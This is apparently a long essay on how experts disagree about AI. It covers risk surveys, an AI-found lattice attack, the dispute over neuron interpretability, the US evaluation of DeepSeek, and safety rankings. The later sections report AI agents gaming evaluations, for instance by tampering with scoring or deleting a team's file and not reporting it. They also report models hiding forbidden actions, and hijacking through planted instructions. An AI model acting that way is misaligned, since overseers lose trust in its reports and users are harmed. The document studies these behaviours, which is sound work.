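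People who knew less about the safety literature were less worried about AI risk. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 percent thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If that is right, teaching people about the research would reduce this scepticism, and a consensus might follow.

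The link is weak, however. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated is −0.23, so either answer accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the other. Much of the correlation may also come from a few people. The safety researchers in the sample, most of whom came from the fellowship programme that Field attended, knew the terms and were very worried. Their published averages are all exact sevenths, which suggests that there were seven of them. If those seven scored two points higher than everybody else on the five-point familiarity scale, they alone could produce a correlation of about −0.16. In that case, the survey would mainly show that safety researchers know the terminology of their own field.

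Field did run an experiment that could test whether knowledge causes concern. Each participant rated nine statements before and after reading one short text, chosen at random. Three of the texts were warnings, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention catastrophe. Participants became slightly more worried, but the change was too small to rule out chance, and it was similar whichever text they had read.

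That is weak evidence against the idea that knowledge causes concern. The reading took under five minutes, and 87 people reached that stage, or about 22 per text. Only a very large effect would have been visible in groups that small. The Forecasting Research Institute's debate is stronger evidence against Field's explanation, because weeks of study hardly changed the sceptics' estimates, though these sceptics may have been unusually hard to persuade.

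The opposite reading is that people who already worry about AI seek out the literature, since they are unlikely to learn a phrase like "coherent extrapolated volition" by accident. The imagined student in Ahmed and colleagues' account partly fits this reading. She joins a group because she cares about the ethics of her work, and she reads the technical papers later. But she also reads *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, before she chooses a career. Many real researchers likewise say they joined the field because of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject. A popular book may cause the worry that later leads someone to the technical literature, so both readings can be true of the same person at different ages.

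The most concerned participants knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the others did, so a sceptic could use Field's own logic to argue that fear of AI comes from not knowing how it works. Neither inference is reliable, and people should be careful about explaining disagreement by ignorance. People can also hold an idea without knowing its name. In the sample, 51 percent agreed that advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to the idea of instrumental convergence.

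A better study would follow several hundred new doctoral students for five years and ask them every year what they know and how worried they are. Researchers could also allocate places on an oversubscribed safety course by lottery and survey the winners and losers two years later, though the results would apply only to people who had wanted to take the course.

### The view from inside one specialty

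People who work full time on existential risk are at the opposite end of the field from general AI researchers. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in that work, surveyed people about to attend, and 59 respondents agreed to have their replies published. Among these 59, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, well above the 5 or 10 percent in the AI Impacts survey. The median year by which they gave AI a 50 percent chance of being able to do more than 90 percent of today's jobs was 2033.

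Critics immediately objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they already shared certain views, given them essays by prominent members of the same circle to read, and then presented their answers as the views of leaders in the field. One critic guessed that the guests represented about 30 percent of the thinking on existential risk. Another said the organisers should have invited the sharpest dissenters in several groups, including academic machine learning and the campaign for a pause in AI development. People who study the present-day harms of AI would not normally attend a meeting with "existential" in its title.

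An organiser replied that a meeting about existential risk will attract people who worry about it, that the attendees had voted on which essays to feature, and that many had probably answered before reading any. The reply is reasonable about the essays, but it doesn't make the 25 percent a good estimate of what experts in general believe. The organisers had also warned that the sample was self-selected.

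Selection can explain why the median is high, but it should also make the answers more alike. Instead, they ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with the middle half between 14 and 50 percent. These respondents read the same forums, know one another and share a vocabulary, yet they differ widely on the main question of their field.

Some of the spread in the estimates comes from how respondents understood the question. One would not call it disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future, even with no humans like us left alive. Another put extinction below 10 percent and thought a permanent loss of control was much more likely, though not necessarily bad. A third asked how far most of us control our own lives today. Miller's requirement that people use their terms in the same sense is supposed to be easiest to meet within a single specialty, but these respondents did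 not share a meaning of "disempowerment", so it is unclear which outcome the 25 percent refers to.

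## Two narrow fields in 2026: agreement in cryptography, dispute in interpretability

The guests at the existential security summit disagreed widely, but a small specialty can sometimes agree quickly. Late in 2026, two other specialties each had to judge a surprising result. Cryptographers reached a verdict within days, while researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, are still arguing.

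### An attack on a very regular grid

Much of the internet's encryption relies on problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Nobody has built one, but spies can record encrypted messages today and read them if one is built. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore published replacement standards. They include ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. ML-KEM already protects about 70 percent of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

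Both standards rest on lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the corners of the squares on graph paper, but the lattices used here are badly skewed and have hundreds of dimensions. If a spot is marked close to a corner on graph paper, it is easy to see which corner is nearest, but nobody knows a fast way to find the nearest point in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly speaking, an ML-KEM public key is a spot close to a grid point, and the private key identifies that point.

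Writing down a random grid with 256 rows and 256 columns takes 65,536 numbers. ML-KEM uses a more regular grid made of blocks. Within a block, every row is a shifted copy of the first with some signs changed, so 256 numbers describe the whole block. This keeps the keys small, but it also gives an attacker a pattern to exploit.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published proofs, found by an internal Claude model, that a quantum computer can exploit the pattern if the blocks are big enough. If a block has *n* rows, the cost of earlier attacks grows exponentially with *n*. The cost of the new one grows roughly like *n* to the power of log *n*, which is much slower. Leaving out every other factor, the two kinds of growth look like this:

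| Block size *n* | Exponential growth, 2 to the power *n* | New attack, *n* to the power log *n* |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁶⁴ |
| 512 | 2⁵¹² | 2⁸¹ |
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2¹⁰⁰ |

These are not estimates for any real system. ML-KEM and ML-DSA always use blocks of 256. Their stronger versions have more blocks, and the computation required for the new attack rises very steeply with the number of blocks.

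### What the reviewers agreed on

Anthropic had shown its results to several cryptographers on 16 November, and rumours soon spread on social media, where people wrongly claimed that the lattice work had broken RSA, an older and very common system. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Scott Aaronson's account of a cryptocurrency executive who posted a scrambled version of the paper's title to prove that he knew it. Someone else then recovered the title by using two AI models to help guess every plausible one.

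Meanwhile, 21 people, mostly academic cryptographers, formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Otto's *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (2026) reported the launch on 29 November. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published a day later, estimates that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, even against the weakest versions of the two standards and under assumptions that favour the attacker. Guessing the 256-bit key that ML-KEM produces would take less work, at most 2²⁵⁶ tries. The group advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards, because a far smaller quantum computer could break the systems they replace.

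Others soon agreed. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) of the security company Trail of Bits told users of the standards to do nothing for now, because a rushed change of keys was the greater danger. On 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its standards, but it did not explain its reasoning.

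CIRG expects improved versions of the attack soon but doesn't know whether they will make the standards easier to break. Aaronson thinks the practical effect may depend strongly on whether somebody can reduce the overhead of extra blocks. This matters because a large data centre can already do the 2⁶⁴ ordinary operations in the table's first row, so nearly all the protection against this attack comes from the number of blocks and from factors that the table leaves out. Anthropic itself said that the result had lowered its "long-term confidence" in both standards, and CIRG wants NIST to standardise systems based on other mathematics, even if they are less efficient.

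The cryptographers therefore agreed that this attack needs more resources than previously known attacks, and that those were infeasible too. They did not estimate the probability of a better attack next year or say that encryption in general is safe.

### The reviewers' interests

Several of the people judging the result had something at stake. Anthropic chose whom to brief, and NIST was judging its own standards. CIRG lists members from IBM Research, which works on quantum computers, and from the venture capital firm a16z, although all members serve in a personal capacity. Two members, Vadim Lyubashevsky and Chris Peikert, also have a scientific stake. In a 2012 paper with Oded Regev, they claimed "very strong hardness guarantees" for encryption built on regular grids, and Lyubashevsky helped design the schemes that became ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

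The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, a persistent critic of their work, challenged the 2012 guarantee in June on his cr.yp.to blog (2026). The proof assumes that certain problems on very regular grids are hard, and he argues that no expert would now base security on those grids. Five months later, Anthropic's model found an attack that exploits this sort of regularity.

Even so, the panel's verdict doesn't seem to reflect its members' interests. It called for more diverse designs despite some loss of efficiency, which is an odd recommendation from people protecting their own invention. People who didn't help design the standards reached the same view, including Ryan and a cryptographer at the University of Auckland who thought the discovery over-hyped, as News Wire's *Anthropic AI finds theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) reported. And any doctoral student could make a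 career by showing that the panel had overestimated the difficulty of the attack. On Miller's account, shared knowledge is the most likely explanation of agreement like this.

### Whether a neuron has a meaning

The dispute in interpretability is about the smallest working parts of a neural network. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number called its activation. If each neuron stood for one recognisable thing, engineers could inspect a model by reading its neurons, and might notice deception or dangerous knowledge before the model acted on it.

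Early results were discouraging. In an image-recognition network called InceptionV1, researchers found a neuron that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several concepts on the same neurons. For example, a network with two neurons and three concepts could represent "cat" by activating the first neuron, "car" by activating the second, and "violin" by activating both. Each neuron would then have two unrelated meanings. A picture of a cat on a car would activate both neurons, just as a violin does, but such pictures are rare, so the overlap would cause few errors.

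If superposition is typical, an engineer learns very little from reading single neurons. Many researchers therefore train a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to separate the mixed concepts, and study its output instead of the neurons.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, himself included, had misread the evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and earlier helped develop methods for probing neurons at OpenAI. He now thinks the famous neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. He also went back to the last layer of InceptionV1, where researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons. Ordinary design improvements, with no change in the network's size or training data, make 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. On this view, the confusion came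 from the faults of one old network and from weak tools.

He estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in language models have one main function, if one counts positive and negative activations separately. He calls all this a working hypothesis.

Goodfire followed with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied a language model made of many sub-networks, or "experts", that uses only a few of them for each word or word fragment. The team kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent, so most of the neurons do little at any given moment.

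Two researchers at Anthropic reached a similar view using a different method. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as at what activates it. One neuron became active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel author John, and in both cases it pushed the model towards the word "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer.

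A neuron could pass this test by serving one concept at a time, even if it serves unrelated concepts in different texts. The result counts against the idea that neurons usually serve two concepts at once, but it doesn't show that each neuron has a single meaning.

### The replies

Some readers called Cammarata's essay a major moment in the history of science. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

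Cammarata's 90 percent and Hilton's 0.01 percent measure different things, so the large gap between them doesn't necessarily mean the two disagree. Someone might know the main meaning of nine in ten words in a foreign language and still be unable to follow a legal contract. Similarly, knowing what most neurons mainly do doesn't explain how millions of them together produce a decision.

A more useful reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), repeated Goodfire's test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each needed to stay within the same 2.9 percent rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9 percent of its neurons for each fragment of text and the largest only 21.5 percent. But the largest has about 35 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many for each fragment. Goodfire can point to the smaller share of neurons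 that larger models use, and its critics to the larger number that people would have to read. There is no rule for choosing which measure decides whether a network is "clean".

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised the Goodfire work but asked whether it served the field's original purpose, which was to explain and even foresee bad behaviour in unexpected situations. A neuron's main job may be the wrong thing to look at for that. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that mostly deals with Colorado and, on rare occasions, with tornadoes. If the rare job were sabotage, an auditor who knew only the main one would miss it.

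Practical tests avoid some of this argument, because an engineer could find the results useful without deciding whether superposition is real. A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested neurons as a way to detect harmful text. They usually did better than a search for keywords or similar texts and worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons were also about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

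Ten days after the two studies appeared, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explained why Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. Jack Lindsey writes that a complete account has proved difficult and that safety work needs help sooner. Newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning will miss more. Anthropic also has to investigate cases in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. The team now favours research likely to be useful within 6 to 18 months, including tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools for monitoring, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

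This doesn't refute Cammarata, since a full explanation of a network could still take too long even if its neurons were perfectly readable. But a leading team has changed course while the dispute is open, and a field can abandon a question without agreeing on the answer.

### Why only one field reached a verdict

The clearest difference is that cryptographers had already agreed on what counts as failure. A scheme is broken if an attack needs less computation than its designers promised, even if nobody could carry it out. Martin calls this an infamously low bar, but everyone uses it, and an attack that needs more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations doesn't meet it.

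Interpretability has no such standard. Researchers can judge a neuron by what activates it, by what it adds to the output or by how well a description predicts its behaviour, and a neuron can pass one test and fail another. The larger units are no clearer. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues in *Slouching Towards Interpretability* that researchers still need a better account of what a "circuit" (a group of neurons that work together) is.

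Public evidence also helped the cryptographers agree. Anthropic published its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument, and anyone can read the standards and recalculate how much computation the attack needs. Interpretability researchers can check each other's work nearly as well on open models, since inneratom-ai repeated and extended Goodfire's test in 18 days. Outsiders can't repeat such tests on the strongest models, because companies keep those private.

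Cryptographers lost the same advantage that week. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had privately reported discoveries about encryption already in use. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers, did not affect the new standards and posed no immediate threat to the public, but they did not name the affected algorithms.

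*What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) inferred from official guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common family of systems, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, and that RSA might do as a stopgap. Cloudflare's chief executive advised people to assume that RSA was affected too. A former official of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency, said people were reading too much into the announcements. All three know what "broken" means, but they had to guess because they had no published attack to examine.

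That episode also makes it less clear that cryptography has a body entitled to speak for it. NIST is responsible for the civilian standards, but Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that its statement didn't seem to address the secret findings at all. The most useful technical information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. The independent experts who knew the details were, as Soghoian understands it, sworn to secrecy. CIRG has no legal authority, but people listened to it because of its members and its published reasoning. Interpretability has no equivalent of NIST or CIRG. Its researchers answered Cammarata on company websites and LessWrong, and nobody could issue a finding on behalf of the field. A panel might not help much, though, because its members would first have to agree on a definition.

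The difference in speed is the easiest to exaggerate. CIRG gave its verdict 14 days after its members first saw the results, and NIST followed three days later. Other disputes in cryptography have also ended quickly. According to Keyfactor, a security company, one argument seemed to threaten the lattice standards until three researchers proved about two weeks later that it could not lead to an efficient attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, on 28 July. Its designers withdrew it 17 hours later, but they had known about the attack since June, as qtonicquantum points out in *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS*.

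These were all narrow questions about a particular attack or argument. The broader question of whether regular grids are a sound basis for encryption was already in dispute before Anthropic's papers, 14 years after Lyubashevsky, Peikert and Regev offered their guarantee. The argument over mixed neurons began only around 2020. Interpretability researchers can also settle narrow questions quickly. For example, anyone with the right open model and enough computing power can check whether silencing 92 percent of the neurons in its chosen experts raises the error by 2.9 percent.

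## Disputed test criteria: the US evaluation of DeepSeek and two safety rankings

Cryptographers could judge the lattice attack within two weeks because they already agreed on what makes a scheme "broken". People who test AI models have no such agreement. They choose which properties to measure, which models to compare and what score is good enough, and any of these choices can favour one company or country over another. In 2025 the US government tested models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models. In 2026 a security start-up and a campaigning non-profit each published a safety ranking, and the two rankings put different companies first.

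### What the US centre found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, which also publishes the lattice standards, and NIST belongs to the US Department of Commerce. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones, OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on 30 September 2025, gives these main results:

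| Property | DeepSeek model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | V3.1 | The best US model solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking |
| Cost | V3.1 | One US model did about as well for 35% less on average |
| Hijacking of agents | R1-0528 | 12 times as likely as US frontier models to obey malicious instructions |
| Jailbreaking | R1-0528 | Answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for US models |
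| Chinese government narratives | DeepSeek models together | Repeated four times as many as US models did |

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser or an email account. Attackers hijack an agent by planting instructions in material it reads, so that it works for them instead of its user. Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a model ignores its safeguards.

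The jailbreaking result is easier to interpret than the hijacking result because NIST gives both rates. For hijacking, its announcement gives only a ratio, and "12 times as likely" could mean 12 percent versus 1 percent or 60 percent versus 5 percent. That difference would matter to a company deciding whether to let an agent read its email.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the report made clear that "American AI dominates" and showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The second claim goes well beyond the test, which included only one foreign company and so can't show whether a French or Korean model would be as easy to hijack.

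### Which models to compare

CAISI compared DeepSeek's performance with that of the best American model but its cost with that of a smaller one, as Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* points out. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the smaller model as GPT-5 mini. The test therefore did not show that any one American model was both much better and much cheaper than DeepSeek, although a reader could easily get that impression from NIST's announcement that DeepSeek lagged in performance and cost.

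Still, it makes sense to compare costs between models that do about equally well, because a low price is no use if the model fails at the task. CAISI also chose the DeepSeek models generously, using the most capable, V3.1, to test performance and the most secure, R1-0528, to test security.

The comparison between downloaded and hosted models is harder to defend. People can run DeepSeek's models on their own computers, but they can use GPT-5 and Opus 4 only through a company's service, where the company can add filters and ban abusers. OpenAI's gpt-oss, which anyone can download, would be the natural match, but NIST's announcement gives only one combined jailbreaking figure for the American models.

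The significance of the 94 percent figure depends on who is using the model. As NIST (2026) noted in a later evaluation, people who host a model themselves can get round its safeguards however robust they are, so a criminal who runs it at home hardly needs a jailbreak. The default behaviour matters a lot to a bank that uses the model in a customer chatbot. Hijacking harms the user, who therefore has no reason to remove the protection against it. This makes the hijacking result the more informative of the two security results for most buyers, even without the underlying rates.

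### What depends on a national viewpoint

A hospital in Brazil that is choosing a model would want to know how well it works, what it costs and how easily strangers can hijack it, so these criteria are not specific to American interests. The test of Chinese government narratives is more closely tied to those interests.

CAISI asked politically sensitive questions and counted how often the answers contained "inaccurate and misleading" narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives rates for V3.1 of 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese, against 2 to 3 percent for the American models. For someone who writes in English, "four times as many" therefore means a difference of a few percentage points. The agency Winsome Marketing complained that CAISI did not specify the narratives or explain how it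 judged accuracy. The complaint about accuracy seems mistaken, because CAISI's full report has a section on the method.

Part of this test is universal, since historians anywhere can mark a model wrong for denying that a massacre happened. But CAISI looked only for the Chinese government's falsehoods, which gave American models a natural advantage. An evaluator in Brazil might want to test for the US government's as well. A neutral version would collect disputed official statements from, say, ten governments and have historians from other countries judge the answers, though DeepSeek might still come last.

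The effect also varies more with language than with the model's nationality. NIST separately reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had enlarged the set of questions, so these figures aren't comparable with V3.1's. A Spanish newspaper and a Taiwanese one would reasonably draw different conclusions about the same model.

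Two other findings can be read as good or bad, depending on the reader. NIST listed the spread of Chinese models alongside the risks and reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025, which DeepSeek would consider a success. CAISI counted hacking skill as performance, so DeepSeek's low score appears as a weakness, though anyone worried about criminals using AI would see it as good news.

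Critics are suspicious of the evaluation because of the centre's mandate. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, but the centre is also the American industry's main point of contact in the government, so it works with American companies while judging their competitors. Still, a government has good reason to examine software that millions of its citizens download, and the mandate doesn't change the test results. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, anyone with enough computing power can repeat the public benchmarks, though outsiders have to trust the centre's results on the private ones.

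### The evaluations of 2026

CAISI's later reports were not uniformly bad for Chinese companies, which suggests that it does not exist only to embarrass them. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), published in May, the centre called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested and found it cheaper than a comparable American model on 5 of 7 benchmarks. In July NIST described GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaking than the other downloadable Chinese models it had evaluated. NIST's report on the model has chapters on capability, hacking skill, agent security and safeguards, but none on government narratives.

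The V4 evaluation also explains how CAISI picked the American match. It removed every US model that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, the word fragment by which companies charge. Only GPT-5.4 mini was left. Depending on the benchmark, V4 cost between 53 percent less and 41 percent more. The prices show why the answer varies:

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
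|---|---|---|
| Text the model reads | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Text the model writes | $3.48 | $4.50 |

Which model is cheaper depends on how much the task requires it to read and write. If both models use the same number of tokens and neither gets the discount for text it has read before, a task with a million tokens to read and 100,000 to write costs $2.09 on V4 and $1.20 on GPT-5.4 mini. With the two amounts swapped, it costs $3.65 on V4 and $4.58 on GPT-5.4 mini.

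CAISI and DeepSeek disagreed more sharply about capability. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The six-month gap between these estimates comes mainly from the choice of tests. A faulty set-up probably isn't the cause, because CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on one science benchmark. CAISI included tests that DeepSeek had left out, and V4 did worse on several of them. Two of the added tests had questions that a developer couldn't have trained on.

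CAISI's defence here is a good one, because it fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing any results. (One of its charts does show only benchmarks on which V4 lagged, but the eight-month estimate uses the full set.) It then combined the results with a method from school testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

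1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI rescaled the abilities so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 scored 800. On a task where V4 has an even chance of success, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent. The formula gives each model a single ability score for all tasks, from hacking to geometry. This makes it easy to draw a trend, but the score doesn't show that V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks.

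### Two governments drop the word "safety"

CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Lutnick renamed it. Gray Swan's *Latest News* still used the old name that April, when the institute joined a British competition as co-judge. Lutnick said that censorship and regulation had for too long operated "under the guise of national security", and that the new centre would help American companies innovate while keeping their systems secure. Its duties included assessing foreign AI and protecting American companies from burdensome regulation by other governments.

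Britain had moved first, in February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change.

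The British explanation narrowed the list of harms, while the American one also treated safety rules as part of the problem. Both moved away from the concerns of AI ethics researchers, who consider biased software a central harm. It is a little odd, then, that CAISI's first big publication after the change included a test for political slant.

Both bodies continued to study how AI misbehaves. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. A model that cheats may seem to have a skill when it has only exploited a flaw in the test.

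### Ranking models by how often they cheat

Gray Swan, a security company that grew out of Carnegie Mellon University, began publishing cheating rates for AI agents on 1 December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 benchmarks, and the cheating benchmark had results for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this benchmark consists of 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces, and that the company ran every variant of a scenario five times. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it.

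| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

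Four models that anyone can download scored between 16.6 and 44.1 percent.

The large differences are real, but the small ones may be due to chance. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon could be partly luck. GPT-6.2 Astra's first place seems to rest on a handful of incidents. If 25 scenarios were each run five times, 0.8 percent of the 125 runs would be a single run, though the actual total must be higher because 4.1 percent of 125 isn't a whole number.

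The ranking of models changes with the hazard. On hijacking through planted instructions, Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest, while attackers given 15 attempts had a 94.3 percent chance of breaking Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. On misuse for chemical weapons, Gray Swan reports the chance of failure in a single attempt, which is 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be about 19 percent against Astra and 59 percent against Neon, and Nemotron's 94.3 percent would correspond to about 17 percent per attempt. These conversions are rough because real attempts aren't independent. The published figures can't be compared directly, since they cover different hazards and different numbers of attempts.

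Gray Swan says it funds its public tests itself and follows a written conflict-of-interest policy. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The company announced in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) that it had raised $40 million from investors led by Wing Venture Capital and Madrona, and named Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform. Its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board (Madrona, *Defining The Frontier of AI Security*).

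So a company with ties to OpenAI ranked an OpenAI model first. That would be more troubling if Gray Swan's partners always did well, but an Nvidia model had the worst result on hijacking, even though Nvidia is helping Gray Swan to develop 12 more benchmarks. Gray Swan also publishes its results for anyone to reuse. It sensibly keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this means outsiders can't repeat the test that produced the 0.8 percent figure.

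### Whether a low rate means an honest agent

Even an accurate count of cheating may not show a buyer how the agent will behave at work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. An agent has little reason to cheat when it can do the job. A low cheating score may therefore partly reflect ability, as scores on some other safety benchmarks do, and the same agent might behave worse on a task that it can't finish honestly.

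The same paper found that simple improvements to the test environment cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7 percent, which implies a fall from about 6.5 percent to 0.8 percent with no change to the models. The gap between Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra is only slightly larger than this reduction. Gray Swan gives every model the same scenarios, so this doesn't undermine its ranking, but 0.8 percent describes how a model behaves in a particular set of workplaces.

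Auditors also disagree about how much cheating there is. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) lists three audits of hacking tests, which found cheating rates of 0.3, 3.4 and 37.1 percent. The lowest rate, from NIST, is a share of all the logs it examined, while the other two are shares of successful runs only. The audits also covered different models and used different detection methods. NIST warns that its counts show what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. A fourth audit, reported in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, found a rate of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4.

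Kouremetis, who works for the security company Dreadnode, audited 1,518 runs by 22 models. On average the models passed 41.5 percent of the hacking tasks under normal instructions, but only 26.1 percent without cheating. Cheating therefore accounted for more than a third of their average score. In comparisons like CAISI's, one model may lead another on a capability benchmark partly because it cheats more.

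### Grading companies instead of models

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, grades what companies do instead of what their models do. For the summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), it collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from public documents and a questionnaire to the companies. Seven reviewers then gave each company a grade in each area, and the institute averaged them. The Future of Life Institute scorecard uses American school grades, with 4.0 for an A and 0 for an F. Two of its six areas appear here beside the overall result:

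| Company | Overall | Score | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | C− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D− | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

This order resembles Gray Swan's, though Anthropic and OpenAI swap places. In both rankings, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the best results and xAI does badly. But a single grade for each company can't show differences between its models. Google DeepMind made both Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model that cheated most. The three failing companies are American, Chinese and French, which fits poorly with Lutnick's view that the danger comes from foreign AI.

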